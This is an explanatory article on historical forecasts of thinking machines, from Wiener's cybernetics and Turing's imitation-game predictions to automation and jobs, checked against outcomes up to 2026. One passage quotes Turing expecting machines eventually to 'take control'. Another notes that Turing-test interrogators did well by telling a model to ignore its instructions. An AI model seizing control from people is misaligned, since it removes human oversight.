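# Forecasts of artificial brains, cyborgs and molecular machines, from cybernetics to Kurzweil, and how they turned out

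## What was forecast, and how a forecast can be judged

From the 1940s to the early 2000s, scientists, engineers and popular writers, most of them in Britain and the United States, forecast artificial brains, cyborgs and molecular machines. Many gave dates, and many described how the machines would affect work, war and human life. Enough of those dates have passed to compare the forecasts with events.

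An artificial brain is a machine meant to think by imitating the structure or working of a nervous system. Examples range from a few electronic valves wired like nerve cells to brain emulation, a computer program that copies one particular brain from a detailed scan. A cyborg, a word that dates from 1960, is a living body joined to self-regulating devices that extend what it can do. A person with a pacemaker that fires only when a heartbeat is late comes close, but the device restores a lost function rather than adding a new one. Molecular machines would work at the scale of single molecules. The American engineer Eric Drexler proposed the best-known version, the assembler, which would build objects by placing reactive molecules precisely.

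These forecasts often depended on one another, so a delay in one technology would also delay those that relied on it. Some writers expected molecular machines to scan a brain from the inside, providing the data for brain emulation, or to link nerve cells to computers, joining person and machine far more thoroughly than surgery could.

### Cybernetics and feedback

Much of this thinking began with cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named in 1947. Its central idea is feedback, which means using the measured result of an action to correct the next action. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and switches the heating on if the room is colder than the setting. The heating warms the room, which changes the next measurement and so determines whether the heating stays on. The thermostat can correct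 for an open window or a cold night without detecting either one, because both affect the temperature it measures.

Aiming a gun shows why the size of the correction matters. Suppose the gun points 10 degrees to one side of a fixed target, and at each step a controller turns it back by k times the error. The remaining error is then (1 − k) times the old one. With k = 0.5, the error falls from 10 degrees to 5, then to 2.5, and the gun settles on the target. With k = 2.5, the gun swings 15 degrees past the target, then 22.5 degrees past it the other way, and the error keeps growing. The controller of an anti-aircraft gun also has to aim at a predicted position, because the aircraft keeps moving while the shell is in the air.

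The field started with gun aiming. Wiener's classified wartime work on it inspired a 1943 paper, written with Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow, on how feedback controls behaviour (Husbands, Holland and Wheeler, *The Mechanical Mind in History*, 2008). If the same kind of feedback loop describes both a gun following an aircraft and a hand reaching for a cup, then goal-directed behaviour requires nothing unique to living things. That made an artificial brain look like a project for engineers. But a thermostat also has a goal in this sense and can do nothing except pursue it, so the idea left open how much of thinking consists of such loops.

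Some early builders of brainlike devices were not making forecasts. Husbands and colleagues describe the Ratio Club, a British group of brain scientists, engineers and mathematicians that met mostly between 1949 and 1953. Most members wanted to build "brainlike" devices, some to test theories about real brains, some to create machine intelligence, and some for both reasons. It would be unfair to judge a device as a forecast if it was built to test a theory of the brain.

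### The four parts of a forecast

A forecast about such machines has four parts that can be judged separately: what will be built, by what method, by when, and with what effect on society. Suppose someone had predicted in 1950 that by 1970 a machine made of artificial nerve cells would beat the world chess champion, and that people would then give up chess. A computer did beat the reigning champion in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue won a match against Garry Kasparov. The forecast would have been right about what was built, but its date would have been 27 years too early. It would have been wrong about the method, because Deep Blue won by searching enormous numbers of positions and rating them by rules its programmers had written. It would also have been wrong about society, since people still play chess. The forecast would therefore count as right only if it were judged solely on whether a machine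 beat the champion.

Each added part also makes the whole forecast less likely to be right. If a writer has a 70% chance of being right on each of four independent parts, the chance of being right on all four is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. The parts of a real forecast are rarely independent, so the figure is only a guide. Yet added detail often makes a forecast sound more convincing.

Researchers have changed their minds more than once about how to build intelligent machines. The term "artificial intelligence" comes from the proposal for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the proposers chose it partly to distance themselves from Wiener's cybernetics. Husbands and colleagues describe how programs that manipulate symbols by logical rules then came to dominate the field and moved it away from its biological origins.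 Biologically inspired methods became central again from the late 1980s. A forecaster who favoured artificial nerve cells in 1950 would have looked mistaken in 1975 but looks much better now, when the leading AI systems run on artificial neural networks, which descend from the nerve-cell models of the 1940s. Such a forecast was perhaps only half right, because engineers train these networks on text and other data and do not copy the wiring of any brain.

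Judging forecasts of how machines affect society requires separate evidence. Wiener's warnings about automation and unemployment, for instance, can prove right or wrong whether or not anyone agrees that the machines think.

### Dates, probabilities and calibration

A dated forecast gives a year or period, so it can be found right or wrong. "Machines will one day think" gives neither, and no amount of waiting can refute it. The verdict on an undated forecast therefore depends on when it is judged. Husbands and colleagues wrote in 2008 that, in the overall picture, "we have not yet come very far at all", to counter claims that people would soon download their minds into silicon. Their doubt about that claim has held up well, since nobody has downloaded a mind, but few people today would repeat their broader judgement about machine intelligence.

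Many forecasters also say how sure they are, so a reader can check their calibration as well, meaning how closely their confidence matches how often their forecasts come true. Suppose a writer makes ten forecasts, each with 90% confidence, and five come true. If the writer were well calibrated, we would expect about nine to come true. If the forecasts were independent and each had a 90% chance of coming true, five or fewer would succeed in only about one in 600 such sets, so overconfidence is a much better explanation than bad luck.

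The forecasts' independence matters, though. If all ten assumed that computer chips would keep getting faster at a certain rate, an error in that one assumption could make five of them wrong, which would be closer to one mistake than to five.

The Brier score, a common measure of such a record, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Lower scores are better. Each success here scores (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01, and each failure scores 0.9², or 0.81, so the average is 0.41. Someone who had answered "50%" to all ten questions would have scored 0.25 and been perfectly calibrated without telling anyone which five to expect, so good calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Where a writer gave no probabilities, a scorer can count hits and misses but cannot measure calibration without guessing how sure the writer was.

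A recent forecast of AI progress is an example of one that can be checked. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates a task by how long a human expert needs for it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. In January 2026, when the longest horizon measured on METR's software tasks was about five hours, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast what it would be at the end of the year. Extending the trend since 2019, a little less than two doublings a year, gave somewhat under 20 hours. Cotra chose a median of 24 hours because progress might have sped up, and gave a one-in-five chance of a result below about 15 hours and the same chance of one above about 40.

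By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) already judged the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The measurement was rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models could by then finish tasks of about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week means 40 hours, the result is at the upper edge of Cotra's range. This alone doesn't prove bad calibration, because even if a forecaster is well calibrated, one outcome in five should fall above that edge. METR had also added much longer tasks to its tests in the meantime, so the January forecast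 and the November figure don't refer to quite the same thing, and even a forecast with a date, a unit and stated odds can be hard to score for such reasons.

### Vague wording and hindsight

Most older forecasts are far looser, and a single event can satisfy one reading of a sentence but not another. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof while working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog.

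Accounts of Alpöge's proof differ on who deserves the credit. The certificate congratulates Alpöge and does not mention AI. Euronews, in *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026), credited the machine. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, credited the mathematician in the headline, and Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, gave AI a supporting role. Suppose an old forecast said that "a computer will prove a great theorem by 2026". If the computer has to work alone, Alpöge's proof is a doubtful case, since it took months of repeated work under expert guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) repeats a comparison from *Quanta Magazine* with 377 results that the AI company OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. If help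 from a computer is enough, the forecast came true in 1976, when two mathematicians used one to prove the four-colour theorem about maps.

Hindsight makes it harder to choose fairly between such readings. A reader who knows about smartphones will easily see one in a sentence from 1960 about "personal communicators" and overlook the next sentence, which predicts a helicopter in every garage. Successful forecasts are also quoted and reprinted more often than failed ones, so a collection of famous forecasts contains a disproportionate share of successes. Hindsight can also count against the forecaster, because a correct forecast looks obvious once the result is familiar. Researchers who score large numbers of old forecasts try to limit these biases by choosing the forecasts and the rules for interpreting them before checking any outcomes.

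### What AI could do in December 2026

In December 2026 the strongest AI systems work as agents, programs that take a goal, use software tools and carry out many steps without help. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. AI has also settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September. AI remains weaker at work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on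 Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. No robot can yet match an ordinary adult across the everyday jobs of a house or a building site.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed METR's time horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. So going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A smooth curve of doublings does not show this difference.

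AI agents also do less well in ordinary work than in tests. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported figures from the second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November. Agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared similar company data with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those OpenAI saw internally and 41 times those Google saw. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, and some from real projects being messier than tests, with no written criteria for success.

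For the older forecasts, the most important threshold is human-level machine intelligence, the ability of a machine to do the full range of human intellectual work about as well as a person. The systems of December 2026 do some of that work better than nearly everyone but still fall short on parts of it, so forecasts that machines would reach this threshold before 2026 were wrong. Forecasts of narrower skills, such as proving theorems or writing programs, may well have come true.

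## Early brain models and Turing's dates, 1943 to 1956

In 1943, an artificial brain began to look like something engineers could build. That year, the American neurologist Warren McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts published *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, which described a nerve cell simple enough to replace with a switch. Their model assumed that a cell either fires or does not, and that the wiring between cells never changes. Time passes in steps, each as long as the delay at a synapse, the junction where one cell signals to another. A cell fires if the number of its excitatory inputs that were active one step earlier reaches its threshold, unless an inhibitory input is active.

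A cell with two excitatory inputs, A and B, and a threshold of 2 fires only when both are active. With a threshold of 1, it fires when either is. If the threshold is 1 and B is inhibitory, the cell fires for "A but not B". Three cells can detect that exactly one of two signals is present. One fires for "A but not B", another for "B but not A", and both feed a third cell with a threshold of 1. If only A is active, the first cell fires after one step and the third after two. If A and B are both active, each blocks the other's cell, so the third does not fire.

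McCulloch and Pitts used the same parts to explain an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels warm, while one that stays there feels cold. In their net, the cell for "cold" fires if the cold receptor was active in both of the last two steps. The cell for "heat" fires if the heat receptor was active one step ago, or if the cold receptor was active three steps ago but not two steps ago. A brief touch meets that last condition, but a continuing one does not.

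McCulloch and Pitts proved that a net exists for any condition built from "and", "or", "not" and fixed delays, provided the condition does not require a cell to fire with no input at all. Relays and radio valves can perform the same operations. With a tape and the means to read and write on it, such a net could also compute exactly what a Turing machine can. The British mathematician Alan Turing had described this idealised computer in 1936. These results made it easy to suppose that enough switches could do whatever a brain does.

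McCulloch and Pitts's proof only covers behaviour that someone can specify exactly, and nobody could specify how a person recognises a face. They believed that learning permanently changes real nerve cells, but in their theory they substituted an imaginary fixed net that behaved the same way. They did not regard this formal equivalence as "a factual explanation". In today's artificial neural networks, training adjusts the strength of each connection, so nobody has to specify the behaviour exactly.

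### The homeostat and the tortoises

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wanted to know how a machine could find suitable wiring for itself. His homeostat, finished in 1948, had four linked units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The position of each magnet controlled the current its unit sent to the others, which moved their magnets. If a magnet swung too far from the centre, a switch moved that unit to another of 25 settings, which Ashby had chosen with a table of random numbers. The switching continued until all four magnets settled. The four units had 25⁴, or 390,625, possible combinations of settings. When Ashby reversed a connection or tied two magnets together, the machine usually switched settings until it found a new stable combination.

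Ashby inferred that a brain can adapt without foresight if it changes its connections at random whenever an important variable goes out of bounds, and stops when the variable returns. But if 100 parts each have an even chance of finding a good setting on each try, and all must succeed at once, the search takes about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, tries. If each part can keep a good setting once it has one, about eight rounds are enough. Ashby therefore argued in *Design for a Brain* (1952) that large adaptive systems need parts that can adapt more or less separately.

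W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built two wheeled "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, in 1948 and 1949. Each had two valves standing in for two nerve cells, a light sensor, a touch switch and two motors. A tortoise scanned the room, drove towards moderate light and turned away from bright light. When it hit something, it pushed and turned until it was free. As its battery ran down, bright light stopped repelling it, so it drove into a lit hutch and recharged. In front of a mirror, a tortoise responded to its own lamp by flickering and jigging, and Walter remarked that in an animal this might be taken for self-awareness.

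Walter concluded that the variety of a brain's behaviour depends more on how its cells connect than on how many there are. His conclusion has held up only in part. Robot vacuum cleaners now find their way back to a charger with fairly simple controls, but the systems that hold conversations have billions of connections, and nothing about the tortoises suggested that conversation would need so many.

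### Ashby's case for machines that surpass their designers

An old objection to thinking machines was that a machine cannot do better than its designer, because everything in it came from the designer. Ashby answered this in a 1952 paper, "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?" The designer only has to supply a source of random variety and a test of success, such as winning, and need not know which ways of playing are good. The machine tries out ways of playing and keeps those that win, much as natural selection produced eyes without anyone designing them.

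In 1956 Ashby extended the argument into a design for an "intelligence amplifier". He treated intelligence as the ability to select the right option from many. A person who could recognise a good answer but not find one would state the requirements, and the machine would generate possibilities until one met them. Ashby's example was an economist who wants low unemployment, little violent crime and a minimum family income.

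Producing possible answers is easy, but selecting a good one can take a great deal of work. Finding one good answer among a million by blind trial takes about a million tests. If each test instead rules out half of the remaining candidates, 20 tests are enough, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. An amplifier therefore needs either tests that take very little effort or tests that show which direction to try next.

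Ashby was right about chess. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero, which started with only the rules and random play, learned from games against itself and beat one of the strongest existing chess programs. Its neural network learned which moves to consider, so it did not rely on blind variety. Economic policy is much harder for this method, because no program can run a country over and over to test different policies. Ashby gave no date for either machine.

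### Von Neumann's cautions

The mathematician John von Neumann, who also developed a theory of machines that copy themselves, was more careful about the comparison with switches. He was still working on *The Computer and the Brain* when he died in 1957, and Yale University Press published it the following year. In it, he accepted that a nerve impulse looks like a digital signal, but pointed out that chemical changes in the brain are continuous and that nerves often encode a quantity in how often they fire.

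That code is accurate to perhaps two or three decimal digits, while computers of the time used ten or twelve because errors accumulate in long calculations. An error of 1% at each step can compound to a factor of 2.7 after 100 steps. Von Neumann concluded that the brain must work through fewer steps in sequence, with many cells acting at once, and that its internal "language" is probably not the logic and mathematics people write down. His conclusions challenge any forecast that infers a working brain directly from the logic of switches.

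He also estimated the brain's memory at 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits, the amount that ten billion cells would take in if each received 14 bits a second for about two billion seconds (some 60 years). He assumed that a person never forgets anything, so the figure is closer to an upper limit than an estimate. It is about 280,000 times the highest figure Turing quoted in 1950.

### Turing's forecasts

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to say which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

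Turing predicted that in about fifty years, people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that these figures were a prediction, not the pass mark for the test. An interrogator who guessed would be right half the time, so a machine could meet Turing's figures and still be fairly easy to spot. He also expected that by 2000 people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

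A capacity of 10⁹ binary digits is 125 megabytes. Turing quoted estimates of the brain's capacity from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, favoured the lower ones, and thought that only a small fraction was used for the higher kinds of thinking. The Manchester computer held about 165,000 binary digits. Machines already seemed fast enough, since electronic parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. The main problem was programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the program, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". At that rate they would write 60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 digits, or about 1.1 × 10⁹.

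Turing wanted a quicker way and proposed writing a program like a child's mind, which people would educate, partly through rewards and punishments. The experimenter would try one child program after another and keep the better ones. Turing had taught one such machine a few things but did not consider the experiment a real success, and he admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for the forecast as a whole.

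Turing (1951) argued in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC talk, that if any machine deserves to be called a brain, then any digital computer does, since a computer with enough storage and speed can imitate that machine. He also repeated his end-of-century date in stronger terms, saying that by then it would probably be "extremely difficult" to tell a machine's answers from a man's. In another 1951 talk, quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), Turing expected that machines, once they could think, would soon outstrip people, and that "at some stage" we should expect them "to take control". He gave no date for this. I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, later developed a similar idea into the intelligence explosion.

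Turing gave a much longer estimate in the BBC radio discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* in January 1952. The mathematician Max Newman asked how long it would be before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. Turing replied, "at least 100 years, I should say." The test had also changed, so the longer estimate need not mean he had lost confidence. A jury replaced the single interrogator and had to judge many times, sometimes with a real man in place of the machine. The machine had to fool a considerable proportion of the jury, and Turing set no five-minute limit. Someone could consistently expect a machine to mislead 30% of ordinary people for five minutes by 2000 but not to survive unrestricted questioning before 2052.

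### How the forecasts turned out

In 2000 many home computers had the roughly 10⁹ bits of working memory that Turing had forecast, but programs still could not imitate people as well as he had expected. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, used simple rules to turn a user's statements into questions. From 1991, judges in the annual Loebner Prize contest tried to tell programs from people. In the contest of January 2000, they were right more than nine times in ten after five minutes, and the philosopher James Moor concluded that Turing's 70% forecast had failed. In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman convinced 10 of 30 judges in London that it was human, but it posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and gaps in its knowledge.

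Large language models did much better. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported that the best version of OpenAI's GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of online games, against 66% for real people. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported figures of 54% and 67% in a controlled test with five-minute conversations. Both tests had only two parties, so the interrogator could not compare a machine with a person directly.

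The same researchers released results from a three-party version in 2025. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, later added a 15-minute replication with 205 online participants and 396 games. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, then chose which was human. The earlier five-minute studies involved 126 students and 158 paid online participants, who played 1,023 games. The median game had eight messages. Some models received a "persona" prompt to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture.

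The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human. Guessing would give 50%, and Turing's forecast required 30%.

| System | Students, 5 minutes | Online participants, 5 minutes | Online participants, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
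| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

On this evidence Turing's forecast came true about 25 years late. But the 30% figure is undemanding. ELIZA fooled the online participants in 20 of 73 five-minute games, and with so few games its true rate could be above 30%. Whether a machine meets Turing's figure also depends heavily on who asks the questions, since the Loebner judges of 2000 were much harder to fool than these participants.

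Turing's storage estimate was too low for the method that eventually worked. The version of Llama 3.1 in these tests has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits at 16 bits each, or 6,500 times Turing's figure. The child machine was a better guess, since engineers train language models on examples and then with a form of reward, rather than writing out their knowledge by hand. However, Turing expected the education to take about as much work as a human child's, whereas Llama 3.1 trained on some 15 trillion words and word fragments, far more than anyone hears in a lifetime.

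Later tests have gone beyond five minutes of English. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, because models are trained on less Finnish and everyday Finnish differs greatly from written Finnish. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of 36 final judgements, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. The sample is small, but even the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is about 68% correct, just under Turing's 70%. The model had a slight advantage because it was given the length of the human's answer.

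People do better in other formats. *Who are you?* cites a game in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats and identified their partner correctly 68% of the time, but only 60% of the time when it was a bot. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges identified speakers correctly about 73% of the time in spoken conversation, which Turing's rules excluded.

The 1952 forecast is still open. The Finnish games come closer to the test it describes than the five-minute ones, but they had no jury and did not recruit expert questioners. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions, but few tried either. A jury free to ask anything would soon learn such tricks. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil has a bet on a version with two-hour interviews. Turing's first estimate was too bold, but his second will have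 been too cautious if a machine passes a test like that before 2052.

### The dispute over what passing shows

Turing defended the game by arguing that behavior is also our best evidence that other people think. The philosopher Ned Block objected in 1981 that a machine could pass by looking up each reply in a vast table of sensible conversations, and nobody would call that thinking. No real machine could work this way. If ten different words could follow at each point, a conversation of 100 words would have 10¹⁰⁰ versions, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But the table doesn't have to be practical to show that we can't determine from a transcript alone how a machine produced its answers.

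The experiments also raise doubts about what interrogators look for. Turing imagined questions about poetry, chess and arithmetic. In one of his sample exchanges, the witness takes 30 seconds to add two numbers and gets the sum wrong. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, while 61% included small talk. Ignorance was one of the better signs of a real person. GPT-4.5 probably beat real people because it matched interrogators' expectations of a person, and it rarely did so without the persona prompt. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can act human but are less able to work out for themselves what that requires.

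Jones and Bergen reply that simple tricks cannot be the whole explanation, since a model has to seem more human than the actual person it is compared with. They conclude that the Turing test measures humanlikeness and is at best one piece of evidence about intelligence. Segersven and Henttonen see it as a test of whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular community, and passing also depends on what the judges think machines can do. Finnish judges took colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 exchanges and were right in only two.

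The Turing test is probably better described as a test of humanlikeness than of intelligence. When the researchers removed the persona prompt, GPT-4.5's success rate among students fell from 69% to 28%, though the model was no less intelligent. A test of intelligence should not depend so much on an instruction to use slang. Turing's forecast about language has partly come true. People now routinely talk about chatbots "thinking", but anyone who means it literally can still expect disagreement.

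## Norbert Wiener on automation, unemployment and control, 1948 to 1964

Turing tried to predict when a machine could pass for a person in conversation, but Wiener was more concerned with what much simpler machines would do to jobs and whether people could correct those machines in time. Between 1947 and 1950 he made his main forecasts about work, and he wrote most about control after 1959.

### Machines as slave labour

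In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, an extract from the book *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) described a fast computer as the central nervous system of an automatic factory. Photoelectric cells and thermometers would supply its readings, and motors would carry out its instructions. Gauges would then measure what the motors had done, so the computer could correct its next instruction. Wiener thought such factories needed only an engineering effort like the wartime one on radar.

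The steam shovel had already destroyed the market for digging by hand, since no labourer could live on a wage low enough to compete with it. Wiener expected computers to do the same to the market for routine human decision-making. Skilled scientists and administrators might keep their value, as skilled carpenters had after the first industrial revolution, but a person of average ability would have nothing to sell that was "worth anyone's money to buy".

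Wiener compared automatic machines with slaves because neither earns a wage. The owner pays only to buy and maintain them, and a free worker doing the same job has to accept a wage close to that cost. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) guessed that a computer adequate for factory control would cost a few thousand dollars once makers settled on a standard model. Even if it replaced only one worker, a $5,000 computer running 4,000 hours a year for five years would cost 25 cents an hour, a third of the US minimum wage in 1950.

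This calculation leaves out the sensors, the mechanical hands and the work of fitting them to each job. Wiener considered the sensors a solved problem. Engineers would still have to invent some of the hands, but he thought any competent engineer could find a dozen ways to guide a drill to the right spot on a car frame.

### The date and the depression

In 1949 a large industrial company asked Wiener whether it should go into automatic controls. He refused to help, and on 13 August he wrote to Walter Reuther, the president of the United Automobile Workers. In the letter, now online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), he warned of car assembly lines without employees. He guessed that a critical situation would arise in ten to twenty years, but that large-scale unemployment might come within two years if a war drew workers into the armed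 forces. He suggested that the union help produce the machines and secure the profits for labour, or try to suppress the idea, and he offered to back either course without payment. According to *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, his approaches to the unions never led to the joint planning he wanted.

*The New York Times* also asked Wiener in 1949 to describe the coming machine age, but it never printed the result. *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots* (Markoff, 2013) explains that the Sunday editor asked for a rewrite, and that the paper then wanted to combine it with the first draft, which it no longer had. Wiener, who was travelling in Mexico, gave up. A scholar found the second draft in the MIT archives in December 2012.

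In that essay, *The Machine Age* (1949), Wiener expected computers to replace human judgement at all but fairly high levels, until a routine factory worker was not worth hiring at any price. He warned that if factories went on valuing people as they did then, there would be an "industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". He thought a machine could do anything that people could do in a clear and intelligible way. McCulloch and Pitts's proof had a similar limit, which may exclude some routine work, since a worker who picks the right part out of a bin may be unable to describe how.

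*The Human Use of Human Beings* repeated the estimate of ten to twenty years, which Wiener called rough because he was no expert in economics. He thought a war with a major power such as Russia would cut it to less than five. Time's *Come the Revolution* reported his reasoning that machines would replace the men who went to fight and would stay in use after the war because they were cheaper.

Wiener expected the machines to spread first in industries with a continuous flow of product, such as canneries, steel mills and chemical works, where some were already in use. Assembly lines would follow. He also expected machines to take over much of the bookkeeping and filing, since they played "no favorites between manual labor and white-collar labor". He thought the corner grocery and the corner garage would be spared because their work was too small in scale or too varied, and that farm labourers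 would be partly protected. He predicted that the resulting unemployment would make even the depression of the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke". In the 1954 edition he added that two large meetings with business managers had left him less pessimistic.

### What happened to jobs

No such depression came. US unemployment, which had been about 25% in 1933, averaged 5.3% in 1950 and fell to 2.9% in 1953, during the Korean War. It reached 6.8% in the recession year of 1958 and 6.7% in 1961, then dropped to 3.5% by 1969, when Wiener's twenty years were almost over. The Korean War, though not the war with Russia that he had in mind, drew large numbers of men into the services, and automatic factories did not take their places.

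Computers spread quickly. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, counts seven general-purpose digital machines in US manufacturing in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. But the factory without employees was still mostly a plan when the computer scientist Arthur Samuel looked back on Wiener's forecasts (Samuel, 1981). Samuel blamed the difficulty of connecting computers to the physical world. Wiener, like most people in the early 1950s, had not realised how much even the most menial factory task depends on vision. Samuel also noted that office computing had spread much faster than Wiener predicted in a 1952 paper, and that it would have displaced more clerks than factory workers if a growing economy had not needed so much more data processing.

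Automation did put many people out of work. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* quotes an estimate that more than a million factory workers lost their jobs in a first wave that began in the 1960s, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union. But Bailey points out in *Were the Luddites right?* that mass unemployment did not follow.

Wiener's argument had a gap, because machines that replace labor don't always cause unemployment. Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 radios a week, and new machines double what each worker can make. If lower prices raise sales to 2,000, the factory still needs all 100 workers. If sales rise only to 1,500, it needs 75, and the other 25 have to find work elsewhere, perhaps in businesses where customers spend the money they save on radios. They stay unemployed if machines have taken those jobs too, or if total spending is too low. Displaced workers might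 have found jobs in the fields Wiener listed as exceptions, since shops, repair and other services went on hiring.

Wiener still held to the forecast in the preface to *God and Golem, Inc.*, dated August 1963, where he wrote that unemployment from automation was "no longer conjectural". US unemployment averaged 5.7% that year. Many others were worried too. Modern Age's *To get the whole world out of bed* describes the stir over *The Triple Revolution*, a 1964 manifesto on automation and unemployment with 34 signatories, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. At about the same time, a panel of experts at the RAND Corporation forecast trouble with jobs.

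On the other side, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon dismissed the alarm in Dissent's *The Automation Bogy* as a distraction from more urgent reforms. Ludwig (1966) complained that anyone who questioned the official optimism now risked being called naive or gullible. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter had accused the critics of "a competition in ominousness".

Congress set up a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in 1964, and President Johnson appointed Reuther to it. Its 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, found that growth in output per hour had risen from about 2% a year before the end of the Second World War to about 3.2% after it, which was not the break with the past that alarmists described. The commission concluded that technology eliminates particular jobs, while total spending largely determines how many people have work.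 If output per hour grows by 3.2% a year and the number of people who want jobs by 1.5%, the economy has to grow by about 4.7% a year to keep unemployment steady. It grew by about 6% a year from 1964 to 1966, after a large tax cut, and unemployment fell below 4%. Spending and conscription for the Vietnam War also helped lower unemployment, so those years were not a clean test of the commission's conclusion.

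The commission recommended a minimum family income and half a million public jobs for people employers would not hire, which was fairly close to what Wiener wanted. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, he said that society could no longer value people by the jobs they do.

### The evidence on jobs in 2026

Machines can now make many of the routine judgements that Wiener had in mind, yet US unemployment was only 4.0% in November 2026. HRD America, in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026), also reported that hiring had stalled. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. Companies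 may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count leaves out people they decided not to hire.

Goldman saw the pressure in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, so it has reached offices before the assembly lines that worried Wiener most. It also estimated that construction jobs tied to data centres were 319,000 above trend. A gain at one stage of a job does not always bring an equal gain in the finished product. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan described in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

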